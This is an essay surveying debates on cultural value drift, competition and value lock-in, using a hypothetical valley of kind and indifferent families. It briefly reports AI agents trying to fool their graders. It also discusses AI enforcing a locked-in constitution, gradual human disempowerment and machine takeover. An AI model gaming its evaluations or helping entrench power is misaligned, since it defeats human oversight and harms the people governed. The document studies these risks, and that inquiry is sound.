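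Hanson thought that hostility to outsiders explained much of the fear of AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he accused people of "othering" artificial minds, partly out of prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly out of a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. He told Mowshowitz that some group loyalties make evolutionary sense, since people who favour their own family or region promote some of their own genes or ideas. He said that favouring one's own generation over later ones makes no such sense, and called such loyalties infertile. Aaronson objected that we need moral reasoning, not evolution, to decide which loyalties we ought to have. He also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to survive, which far more people would defend.

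Some fears are also based on evidence. Hanson wrote in 2023 that developers monitor and test artificial agents in great detail, so a murderous turn would be a sudden and radical change. But in 2026 some OpenAI agents tried to fool their graders. A person who therefore worries about what such agents would do with more power may be responding to their behaviour rather than to what they are made of.

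### The debate with Katja Grace

Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace debated whether anyone can say which values have to survive. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace thought it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. She suggested that people's ways of getting what they want have changed a great deal, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

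Grace gave machines that wanted only profit as an example of a bad change. Hanson replied that people want profit too. Grace thought they want it mainly so that others will like them. Hanson answered that people can't tell which of their goals are basic, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit. He argued that if we don't know this about ourselves, it is hard to judge whether a machine acts for the right reasons.

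Grace then described a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows. She was fairly sure it would lack whatever she cared about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that was. This is a good answer, since people who can't define health can still tell when someone is seriously ill.

Hanson asked how cheaply Grace could have what she wanted. If the ledger world lacked experience, builders could add an "experience" module to every machine, and he guessed that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for it. Grace suspected that many people would prefer cooks and chauffeurs that felt nothing. The same doubt applies to altruism. Buyers may want a machine that is considerate towards them, but a company buying a machine to negotiate its contracts has little reason to pay extra for sympathy with the other side.

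Hanson's hardest question was how abstractly to describe what is worth keeping. Someone may not mind if a favourite song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music, or even if music disappears as long as people enjoy something equally complex and expressive. He could find no principle for choosing one level over another. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value.

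The founders can use her answer without a general principle. They may accept the end of bedside visits if neighbours find other ways to help one another, and the end of village life if people in cities still care about strangers. But if they asked only for some form of cooperation, the indifferent families would already qualify, even though they would leave the stranger lying in the road. So the founders have a reason not to define what they want to preserve that broadly, even if they can't say exactly how broad is too broad.

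Hanson also thought it unfair to deny our descendants the freedom to choose what they become. He expected that computers would have turned out poorly if people in 1960 had decided what every later computer could be like, or had thought about computers for twenty years before building any. He feared that humanity would try to use global control to prevent strange futures, never leave the solar system and slowly decay. Given that choice, he preferred to fill the galaxies with descendants whose values we would find very weird.

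One reader of Grace's post about the debate, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, replied that the fact that human values can change is no argument against the values a person holds now. Another agreed with Hanson that values could drift badly even if artificial minds were as well behaved as people, but hoped that people could learn to judge particular changes before allowing large ones. This reader saw no need to give up after ten years when there were a billion ahead.

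Lantz usefully distinguished drift from catastrophe. Some changes may trap a civilisation in a state it can't leave, and he compared these to rocks in front of a canoe rather than distant shores. Hanson's static world government would be one such trap, and permanent rule by a mind that cared about nobody would be another. The founders could accept that kindness will take forms they can't foresee and still avoid both traps.

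### Change that selection no longer checks

In 2024 Hanson began to warn against changing values. He published *Beware Cultural Drift* in Quillette and discussed it that April on The Jim Rutt Show podcast. He said people hesitate to replace a telephone network because so many other things depend on it, yet they readily change their values about work, family and death, even though far more depends on those values.

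Hanson sorted changes in values by their causes. Some follow a programme that selection favoured long ago, as when people behave differently in crowds. Others happen because successful cultures replace unsuccessful ones. He called everything else drift. We may like such changes, but we have no particular reason to think they will help a culture survive.

Hanson used companies as small-scale evidence about culture. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and can earn a great deal by keeping a firm's culture healthy, but that culture usually gets worse anyway. Industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones. Nations rarely disappear this way, and their leaders have weaker incentives and less power to manage culture. He admitted that large cultures may behave differently from companies, and the comparison can't show that any particular change in a nation's values was harmful.

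Hanson's post *Our Big Oops* (2025) compares humanity to a driver who will leave the road if the car goes too fast or the steering responds too slowly. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, war and disease removed those that went wrong. The world's population was doubling about once in a thousand years, so customs had time to adjust. Now the economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely die. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others. He noted that insular religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 250,000 would number about eight billion after 300 years.

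He also suggested that some drift has a direction. Culture may once have restrained people's natural laziness and selfishness, as Campbell had argued, and wealth may now be undoing that restraint. Hanson thought rich societies were returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and fertility.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. Hanson had accepted strange descendants because he expected selection to keep their values *adaptive*, meaning that the values would help the people or machines who held them to last and multiply. He now fears that selection has become too weak to do so. He made the same complaint in 2009, when he called our era "the most consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive of any era ever". *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, reprints the passage.

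Hanson's appeal to fairness is harder to reconcile with the warning. In the debate with Grace, he asked why descendants shouldn't choose what they become. We are descendants too, and many of us have chosen small families and new moral causes. He now treats these choices as signs that cultural evolution has broken down. If descendants have a right to choose strange values, they presumably have it even when those values lower the birth rate.

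Adaptiveness is also a different standard from goodness. Most people would call a decline in war an improvement, but it appears on Hanson's list of possible drift. He doesn't recommend bringing back war, poverty and disease, and says that doing so would cause severe harm. He argues that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through a lineage needs it to survive. Sidgwick had similarly granted that a society must exist before it can be good.

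Survival is then only a means. If the founders saved their line by raising indifferent children, it would still exist in 1,200 years but would do nothing they had wanted it to do. They would do better to look for a way of life that combined kindness with larger families, perhaps by giving up expensive feasts. Hanson's theory allows for this, because he holds that selection acts on whole packages of habits. The Amish show that a religious group can grow quickly in a rich country, but they are insular, so they are poor evidence about kindness to outsiders.

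Hanson came to feel that his culture had let him down. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his post *Betrayed by Culture*, where he wrote that he would stay loyal to his loved ones but "can't stay loyal to my culture". Cohen would have found this a strange reason to withdraw loyalty, since people don't usually stop caring about a fine old building when they learn it may fall down.

By late 2026 Hanson was both defending artificial minds and warning about drift. He published *Don't Other AIs* in September and *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality* three weeks later. *Directed Culture Trials*, from October, warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". Any deliberate trial of a culture needs a measure of success. Its organisers could count how strangers fare as well as how many children are born, but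 they would need a moral reason to do so, and adaptiveness can't provide one.

### Carlsmith on fearing what is different

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Joe Carlsmith accepted part of Hanson's complaint but pointed out that people such as Yudkowsky generally do care whether artificial minds suffer and don't mind that they are made of silicon. He added that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people, for example, his neighbours may reasonably try to stop him from gaining power.

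Carlsmith reconstructed Hanson's argument as follows. People fear future machines more than future humans because they expect machines to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless. Neither expectation is correct, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism. Hanson disputes these expectations by claiming that machines will resemble us more than people think, and that future humans will resemble us less.

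Carlsmith found the claim about machines poorly supported. Developers may train a machine to fit into the human economy without giving it values much like ours, just as an employee may behave well at work for the salary. It is also unclear whether laws would still protect humans once machines held most of the power to enforce or break them. Aaronson had raised the same objection to Hanson's preference for law over values.

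Carlsmith took the claim about humans more seriously. If human values will drift until the future contains nothing we would care about, even after careful thought, someone who wants a good future has a reason to try to influence those values. Hanson treats this prospect as a reason to accept drift, but it could equally be a reason to intervene.

Hanson might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. But almost everyone is glad they weren't replaced by someone with different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith proposed asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't controlled us. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong and be pleased that later people had abolished it. Hanson can't give this answer, because he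 thinks argument and reflection have played only a small part in changing values.

In the valley example, the test is whether the founders would approve of their descendants if they fully understood them. They might approve of new gods and new kinds of family, but probably not of leaving the stranger in the road, unless someone showed them a reason they had missed. The fact that people who leave strangers in the road have larger families is not such a reason.

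Carlsmith denied that influencing which people come to exist is the same as brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you have done nothing to Sally's mind. But he noted that training an artificial mind that already exists is more like brainwashing, and he remained uneasy about controlling future people's values, even for good reasons.

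### If everyone else is a stranger too

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) makes that unease worse. Yudkowsky had argued that losing one part of human value could ruin the future. Carlsmith asked what this implies about other people, whose values also differ from one's own.

The usual explanation for such fragility is that two goals can recommend the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones when somebody pursues them without limit. Carlsmith borrowed an example from Scott Alexander, in which a utilitarian, a religious believer and a believer in strict rules all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever. If small differences matter this much, a stranger with slightly different values and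 enough power could be as dangerous as a machine.

These differences can be large. Yudkowsky considered a future of pleasant illusions worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome one. They may all come to agree after enough reflection, but nobody has shown that they would. Someone who follows this line of thought will trust nobody else with the future, and can't even trust themselves, since reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly. Carlsmith pictured such a person concluding that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator". He thought that some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards this view, though he did not attribute it to Yudkowsky.

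Carlsmith observed that complete egoists are bound to conflict, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Two altruists can avoid this conflict when both want an injured stranger to recover. But they may still disagree about what is good for people. One utilitarian may want as much happiness as possible, while another wants only to end suffering and would be satisfied with an empty universe. A founder who wanted to preserve altruism by any means could therefore end up trying to control other altruists.

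Carlsmith stopped short of this conclusion because he questioned the scenario behind it. Hardly anyone looks safe if we imagine them remaking galaxies with nobody able to object. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one has that much power. He described our present way of life as involving "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. He also thought many people would do far better with such power than a machine that wanted paperclips. The problem is then partly how to keep power balanced, which people can work on without controlling what everyone else values.

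Carlsmith didn't think a balance of power was enough. A world divided among machines with different goals, such as making paperclips or staples, has no dictator, but it may have nothing good in it either, and humans might be too weak to bargain for a place there. He thought people with good values need enough power to protect those values, but not all the power, and he denied that they must treat those with other values as a paperclip-maximiser would treat us.

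A reader added that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't share one's values, yet few of us would be better off if there were 800 million people instead of eight billion. A smaller share of power is therefore not always a loss, as Bostrom had also shown with his arithmetic about wealth. The reader acknowledged that this could change if the newcomers were warlike or united against everyone else.

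Carlsmith's answer works best against a sudden seizure of power. In the valley, the kind families lose their majority gradually, and no household ever dominates the rest. A balance of power might still protect the kind families' own village when they are one in a hundred. But it would not get help to a stranger on a road through other families' land, unless the founders had persuaded those families to accept some duty to help while the founders still had the numbers to bargain.

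## Designing long-term futures around uncertain values, 2020 to 2026

The valley's founders have to decide what deserves to outlast them before they can bargain over it, and they could be wrong. Since 2020 several writers have asked what institutions people should build if they fear that competition will destroy their values but also suspect that some of those values are mistaken.

### Losses that nobody chooses

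*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) begins with companies racing to build advanced artificial intelligence, which have a reason to skimp on safety when it slows them down. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued that the same pressure applies to anything people value that gets in the way of winning. His present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he wrote, competition could spread countries, companies or machines that make bad values permanent. He called this *value erosion*, which here means a lasting and drastic loss of potential value from competitive pressure.

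Laws against misuse and accidents would not prevent such a loss, because it can happen without malice or carelessness. Dafoe drew a comparison with the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, although it is hard to blame any one person for them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of the race to build human-level AI in which firms believe that being first is enormously valuable. In this model, intense competition can make the race riskier.

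In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI separates what happens from whether it is bad, whereas the word "erosion" already implies that things are getting worse. The paper defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

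Assadi's main example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to decide. Even a band that agreed unanimously to keep its way of life would have lost its land. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe made the general point that once one group adopts a fitter practice, the others must eventually copy it or lose their resources to that group.

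An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. Assadi says it may even be worth choosing, and much of what people now enjoy came from competition. The valley fits his definition because the founders would not have chosen indifferent descendants, but those descendants are healthy and fairly content. Calling the outcome value erosion requires the further moral judgement that it falls drastically short of what was possible. Even a good world can do so if the best available world was many times better.

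Assadi describes two ways competition could decide the future. Technology might stop improving, and the practices that win at that level could then keep winning indefinitely. Or competition could change what people want, so that by the time their descendants had the power to choose, those descendants would no longer want what their ancestors wanted. The founders should worry more about this second possibility, because a late agreement to stop competing would then only preserve the indifference competition had produced.

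He also thinks recent history may be falsely reassuring. Countries keep many inefficient practices without collapsing, but technology is changing too fast for selection to weed out what is inefficient at any one stage. If technology slows down, selection may have time to do so.

### Three ways out

Assadi considers three conditions that might let people escape. The most obvious is a world government, one form of what Bostrom called a singleton, which could ban practices that are profitable but unwelcome. States might create one voluntarily by giving global bodies the power to use force, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million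 years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

People can also coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. States have cooperated in a similar way to protect the ozone layer.

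Rivals with different aims find this harder. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The second could avoid the war by giving up 60 per cent of the disputed land, but the first would then be stronger and could demand the rest. To prevent this, they might sign a treaty and each deposit money that they would forfeit by breaking it, or they might jointly build robots to enforce it. Assadi illustrates the risk in such joint projects with a 2015 programming contest. The winning entry looked like legitimate software for inspecting nuclear warheads, but it would accept an object containing very little fissile material.

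Agreement is unnecessary if defence is much easier than attack. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea. If distance makes settlements in space as hard to attack, their inhabitants could ignore fitter neighbours. Altruists would still have to compete hard until they reached safety, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, and this plan works only if something like the strategy-stealing assumption holds.

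Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone thinks it 70 per cent likely that there will be no world government, 60 per cent likely that coordination will then fail, and 50 per cent likely that defence will then be too weak. This person should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or at least 21 per cent, since a world government could also exist and do nothing about competition. The calculation assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled machines first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of these happens, the figure falls to about 17 per cent.

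These numbers are only illustrative, but the formula shows how much confidence is needed to dismiss the possibility. To bring the minimum below 1 per cent, someone equally confident in each way out would have to think each more than 78 per cent likely if the earlier ones fail. The formula also relies on the premise that competition leads somewhere unwelcome whenever all three ways out fail. Someone who expects generous people to keep having larger families, as Eriksson and colleagues found they did in Europe and America, could reject that premise where kindness is concerned.

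### What prevention could cost

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could be very hard to remove. Its rulers would see no freer country to compare with their own, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. A writer for the Cato Institute, who favours open borders, objects that people can now leave a bad government but could hardly escape a global one.

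Hanson fears decay as well as oppression. In *On Evolved Values* he wrote that the only way he saw to keep descendants from valuing reproduction above all else was for a civilisation-wide government to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens who had kept competing. In his 2022 review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he expected this meeting in roughly a billion years, but thought the civilisation might rot long before then.

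*Will World Government Rot?* (2021) collects the evidence for decay. Programmers keep adding features to large software until its parts depend on one another so closely that any change is difficult, and eventually they write a replacement from scratch. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many firms, and living nature as a whole, keep renewing themselves because new firms and species replace old ones, but a world government would have no other government ready to replace it.

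These comparisons don't establish that a world government would decay, and Hanson posed it as a question. Governments can sometimes renew themselves from within, as when the emperor Justinian had his officials simplify Roman law. One reader suggested that a central body might avoid decay if it dealt only with planet-wide threats and human rights and left its parts free to fail separately. The fear of decay also conflicts with the fear of permanent oppression, since a government that decays will not oppress people forever. Hanson admitted in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that works well and has bad values. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he added that strong government aimed at the wrong goals could make a culture dysfunctional faster, because it would face less competition.

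Assadi also argues that people worry about value erosion largely because they think competition shapes history more than decisions do, and that anyone who thinks so should doubt that a decision to prevent erosion will succeed. He suggests that promoting agreements between states may be wiser than promoting a world government.

### Whether anyone can make values last

A power strong enough to stop competition could also make its own errors permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill called this danger *value lock-in* in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), meaning a state in which one set of values controls the future more or less permanently. Persson and Savulescu explain in *On the prospects of longtermism* that he thinks values tend to be flexible early and rigid later. For example, early Christians could have taken various attitudes to infanticide, but the one they settled on lasted well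 over a millennium. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent, slavery would still exist.

MacAskill's ideal was a *long reflection*, a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate how to live before doing anything irreversible. It would need free speech and a variety of societies, and he considered international limits on the size of any one country's population. He acknowledged the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Persson and Savulescu point out that if those institutions protect tolerance, intolerant movements may grow under their protection and win. Hanson had the opposite worry, that any central power able to protect the debate could also end it and impose its own values.

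Persson and Savulescu also doubt that concern for distant generations will be among the values that last, because it would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide. MacAskill himself took a long time to accept it, and most people favour those close to them and the near future. Persson and Savulescu propose making people less partial through moral enhancement, including by biological means, which would mean improving inherited altruism before trying to preserve it.

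In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explained how AI might make lock-in feasible. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AI to have the goal of enforcing it, and give that AI power over the police and the army. The government could store copies of the original AI in several places and reload it to check later versions that had changed through learning, as if Americans could summon James Madison's ghost to interpret their Constitution. The rulers might also design later citizens to approve of the regime, so they would not need secret police.

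Rulers could build lasting power in stages. MacAskill imagined a government that can secure itself for ten years, then uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. After ten such steps, it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. But if each step fails one time in ten, only about 35 per cent of such governments would get that far, so the risk of failure has to shrink over time.

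In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is more doubtful. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue indefinitely. People who expect compassion to keep growing may be making the same mistake.

He grants that capable agents will want to preserve their goals. An agent that loves books would try hard to avoid becoming one that burns them. A civilisation that managed to preserve its values might also settle into a fixed state after a long period of change. But the values of a society, and even of one brain, come from many competing parts, and there is no single place where anyone could record and protect them. Digital minds will be easier to edit than brains, which could make their values change faster.

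Self-improvement adds another risk, because a mind may accidentally change its goals each time it redesigns itself. If the chance is one in a million per redesign, about 37 per cent of minds would still have their original goals after a million redesigns, but only about one in 22,000 would after ten million.

MacAskill's stored original is a partial answer because it doesn't change between inspections. But it must be able to judge successors far more intelligent than itself, which Tomasik thinks is very difficult. He leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard. Even if a civilisation eventually achieves it, he expects values to drift so far beforehand that people today might find the result almost completely alien. The founders' civilisation could therefore still end up with permanent values, but long after it had lost its kindness.

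### How much a small mistake could forfeit

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future with a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, and with very little suffering among animals or machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if everyone in this world were content, an error could still lose most of what was achievable. Its people might own conscious machines as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with good lives.

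They illustrate the point by treating the value of a future as the product of several scores, each between 0 and 1. With five random scores, the average score is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. One bad score can ruin an otherwise excellent result. Suppose the valley's later inhabitants score 0.9 for health, contentment, freedom and peace, but 0.1 for concern for strangers. The product is about 0.07, a loss of more than nine-tenths of the possible value, whereas a plain average would be 0.74.

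Losing kindness could be a minor flaw or a catastrophe, depending partly on whether other good things keep their value without it. Multiplying the values assumes that they don't. Someone who thinks health and contentment are good no matter who has them or what else is missing should prefer something closer to an average.

Forethought also argues from scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value within reach. A great future would then have to use nearly all the available resources, and in one of the few best ways. If value has a ceiling, a great future can be easier to achieve, because people might come close to the ceiling with far fewer resources. But many views with a ceiling also make a great future hard to achieve, for instance if they count bad things separately,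 so that no amount of good elsewhere makes up for them.

All this depends on how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. On their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with a 50 per cent chance of extinction, is better than getting the second for certain. They accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, since it implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, to many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who still refuses that gamble after careful thought doesn't hold a view on which small errors make a future so much worse.

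### Agreement and trade

If the best futures are such a small target, people will probably reach one only by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether they would come to share that aim. For that to happen, most people with power would have to discover what is good and want it because it is good. Someone who helps the poor, but wouldn't change what they do if they learned that something else was better, doesn't meet this condition.

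Present agreement about health and prosperity is weak evidence that people would come to share the same values on reflection, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. Their views could still diverge, just as two people who set out from one spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If moral realism is true, reflection may lead people to the same answer, but it could be so strange that they don't want to act on it. If antirealism is true, they will find their conclusions easier to act on but have less reason to reach the same ones. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is most plausible if something about the arguments, or about good experiences themselves, leads very different minds to the same view.

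Wealth may also fail to make people generous enough to solve the problem, even when they have all they want for themselves. The essay estimates that billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their investments without touching the capital, but give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a happy and familiar society in the Milky Way, while a few want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade helps less when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes, as worshippers of two rival gods might.

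This suggests that a kind minority may do better beside a selfish majority than beside a hostile and principled one. An indifferent family in the valley might let an ambulance cross its land in exchange for a few sacks of grain, while a sect that saw illness as divine punishment might refuse any offer.

But people who care about others are also easy to threaten. An indifferent family could threaten to injure travellers unless its kind neighbours paid, and the threat would work only because the neighbours cared about the travellers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value, so preventing them is worth considerable sacrifice. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power or if a majority bans what a minority values most. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value,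 if humanity survives, from under 1 per cent of what is possible to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Losing influence by degrees

Trade requires each side to have something the other wants. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose this leverage without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas. As machines take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in another, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

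Lo and Zhao found that helpfulness stops being an advantage once artificial minds can repair themselves, which supports part of this. Neither work shows that people must lose their influence. Owners of machines could still spend the profits on human purposes, and voters could change the law while their votes still count. But both works give a kind minority a reason to agree on terms with its neighbours while they still need it.

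### Four designs for one valley

After about 71 generations, one family in ten in the valley is kind, and nine in ten are indifferent and more efficient. Suppose that land goes to families in proportion to their numbers and that a hundred strangers a year collapse on the roads, spread evenly over everyone's land. Kind families help those who fall on their own land, and the others help nobody. Four arrangements would have these results:

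| Design | Strangers who get help each year now | After another 25 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the founders' values in a law that machines enforce everywhere | 100 | 100 |
| Guarantee the kind families a tenth of the land | 10, plus any help they can buy | 10, plus any help they can buy |
| Keep everyone's share steady during a long reflection, then decide | 10 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| Leave matters to competition | 10 | 1 |

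Making the founders' values permanent law rescues the most people, but nine families in ten must obey a law they don't believe in. The law would also preserve the founders' faults, such as any contempt they felt for people beyond the pass. A moral realist who was certain the founders were right could support such a law. So could an antirealist who cares about strangers unconditionally and expects no argument to change that. Cohen's conservatism supports it less than one might expect, because Cohen would have accepted a much better replacement, and a permanent law rules out every replacement.

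The guaranteed tenth suits people who are loyal to a way of life but claim no right to impose it. It also suits anyone who thinks one secure village achieves most of the value that way of life can have. A utilitarian will object that ninety strangers still lie in the road. Trade could reduce that number. If the kind families can spare 120 sacks of grain a year, and each rescue on a neighbour's land takes two sacks, including what the neighbour receives for permission, they can save another sixty people. However, the guarantee depends on whoever enforces it, and the indifferent families may come to control the courts.

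MacAskill prefers to protect reflection. He recommends working towards "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future. Realists who are unsure which moral claims are true have reason to agree, as do antirealists who think value depends on what people would want after careful thought. Singer's account of moral reasoning offers some hope that the indifferent families would come to care about strangers.

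The selfish majority may have no interest in reflecting, or they may reflect carefully and stay as they are. If the valley then decides by vote, they win by nine to one. Reflection protects altruism better if it starts while kind people are still numerous. Delay also harms the people who would have been helped. If ninety strangers a year go without help for 25 generations, that is about 56,000 people.

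Competition has the worst result in the table, but some people could still choose it. Hanson would say that a lineage has to survive before it can achieve anything. A hedonist might favour the indifferent families if they were happy enough to outweigh the suffering on the roads. Others may think that any authority strong enough to protect the kind families would be more dangerous than their decline.

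The valley could also combine the designs. It could guarantee the kind families a tenth of the land, oblige everyone to help the injured in the meantime, and let later generations change any rule except the few that keep further change possible. This would suit founders who doubt some of their own values, because kind people would still be there to help decide. It doesn't remove MacAskill's paradox, since somebody must choose the rules that are hardest to change. If changing those rules takes more than nine votes in ten, the kind families have a veto as long as they are at least a tenth of the voters. Guaranteeing them land doesn't guarantee them that share of the vote, because the other families may keep having more children than they do.
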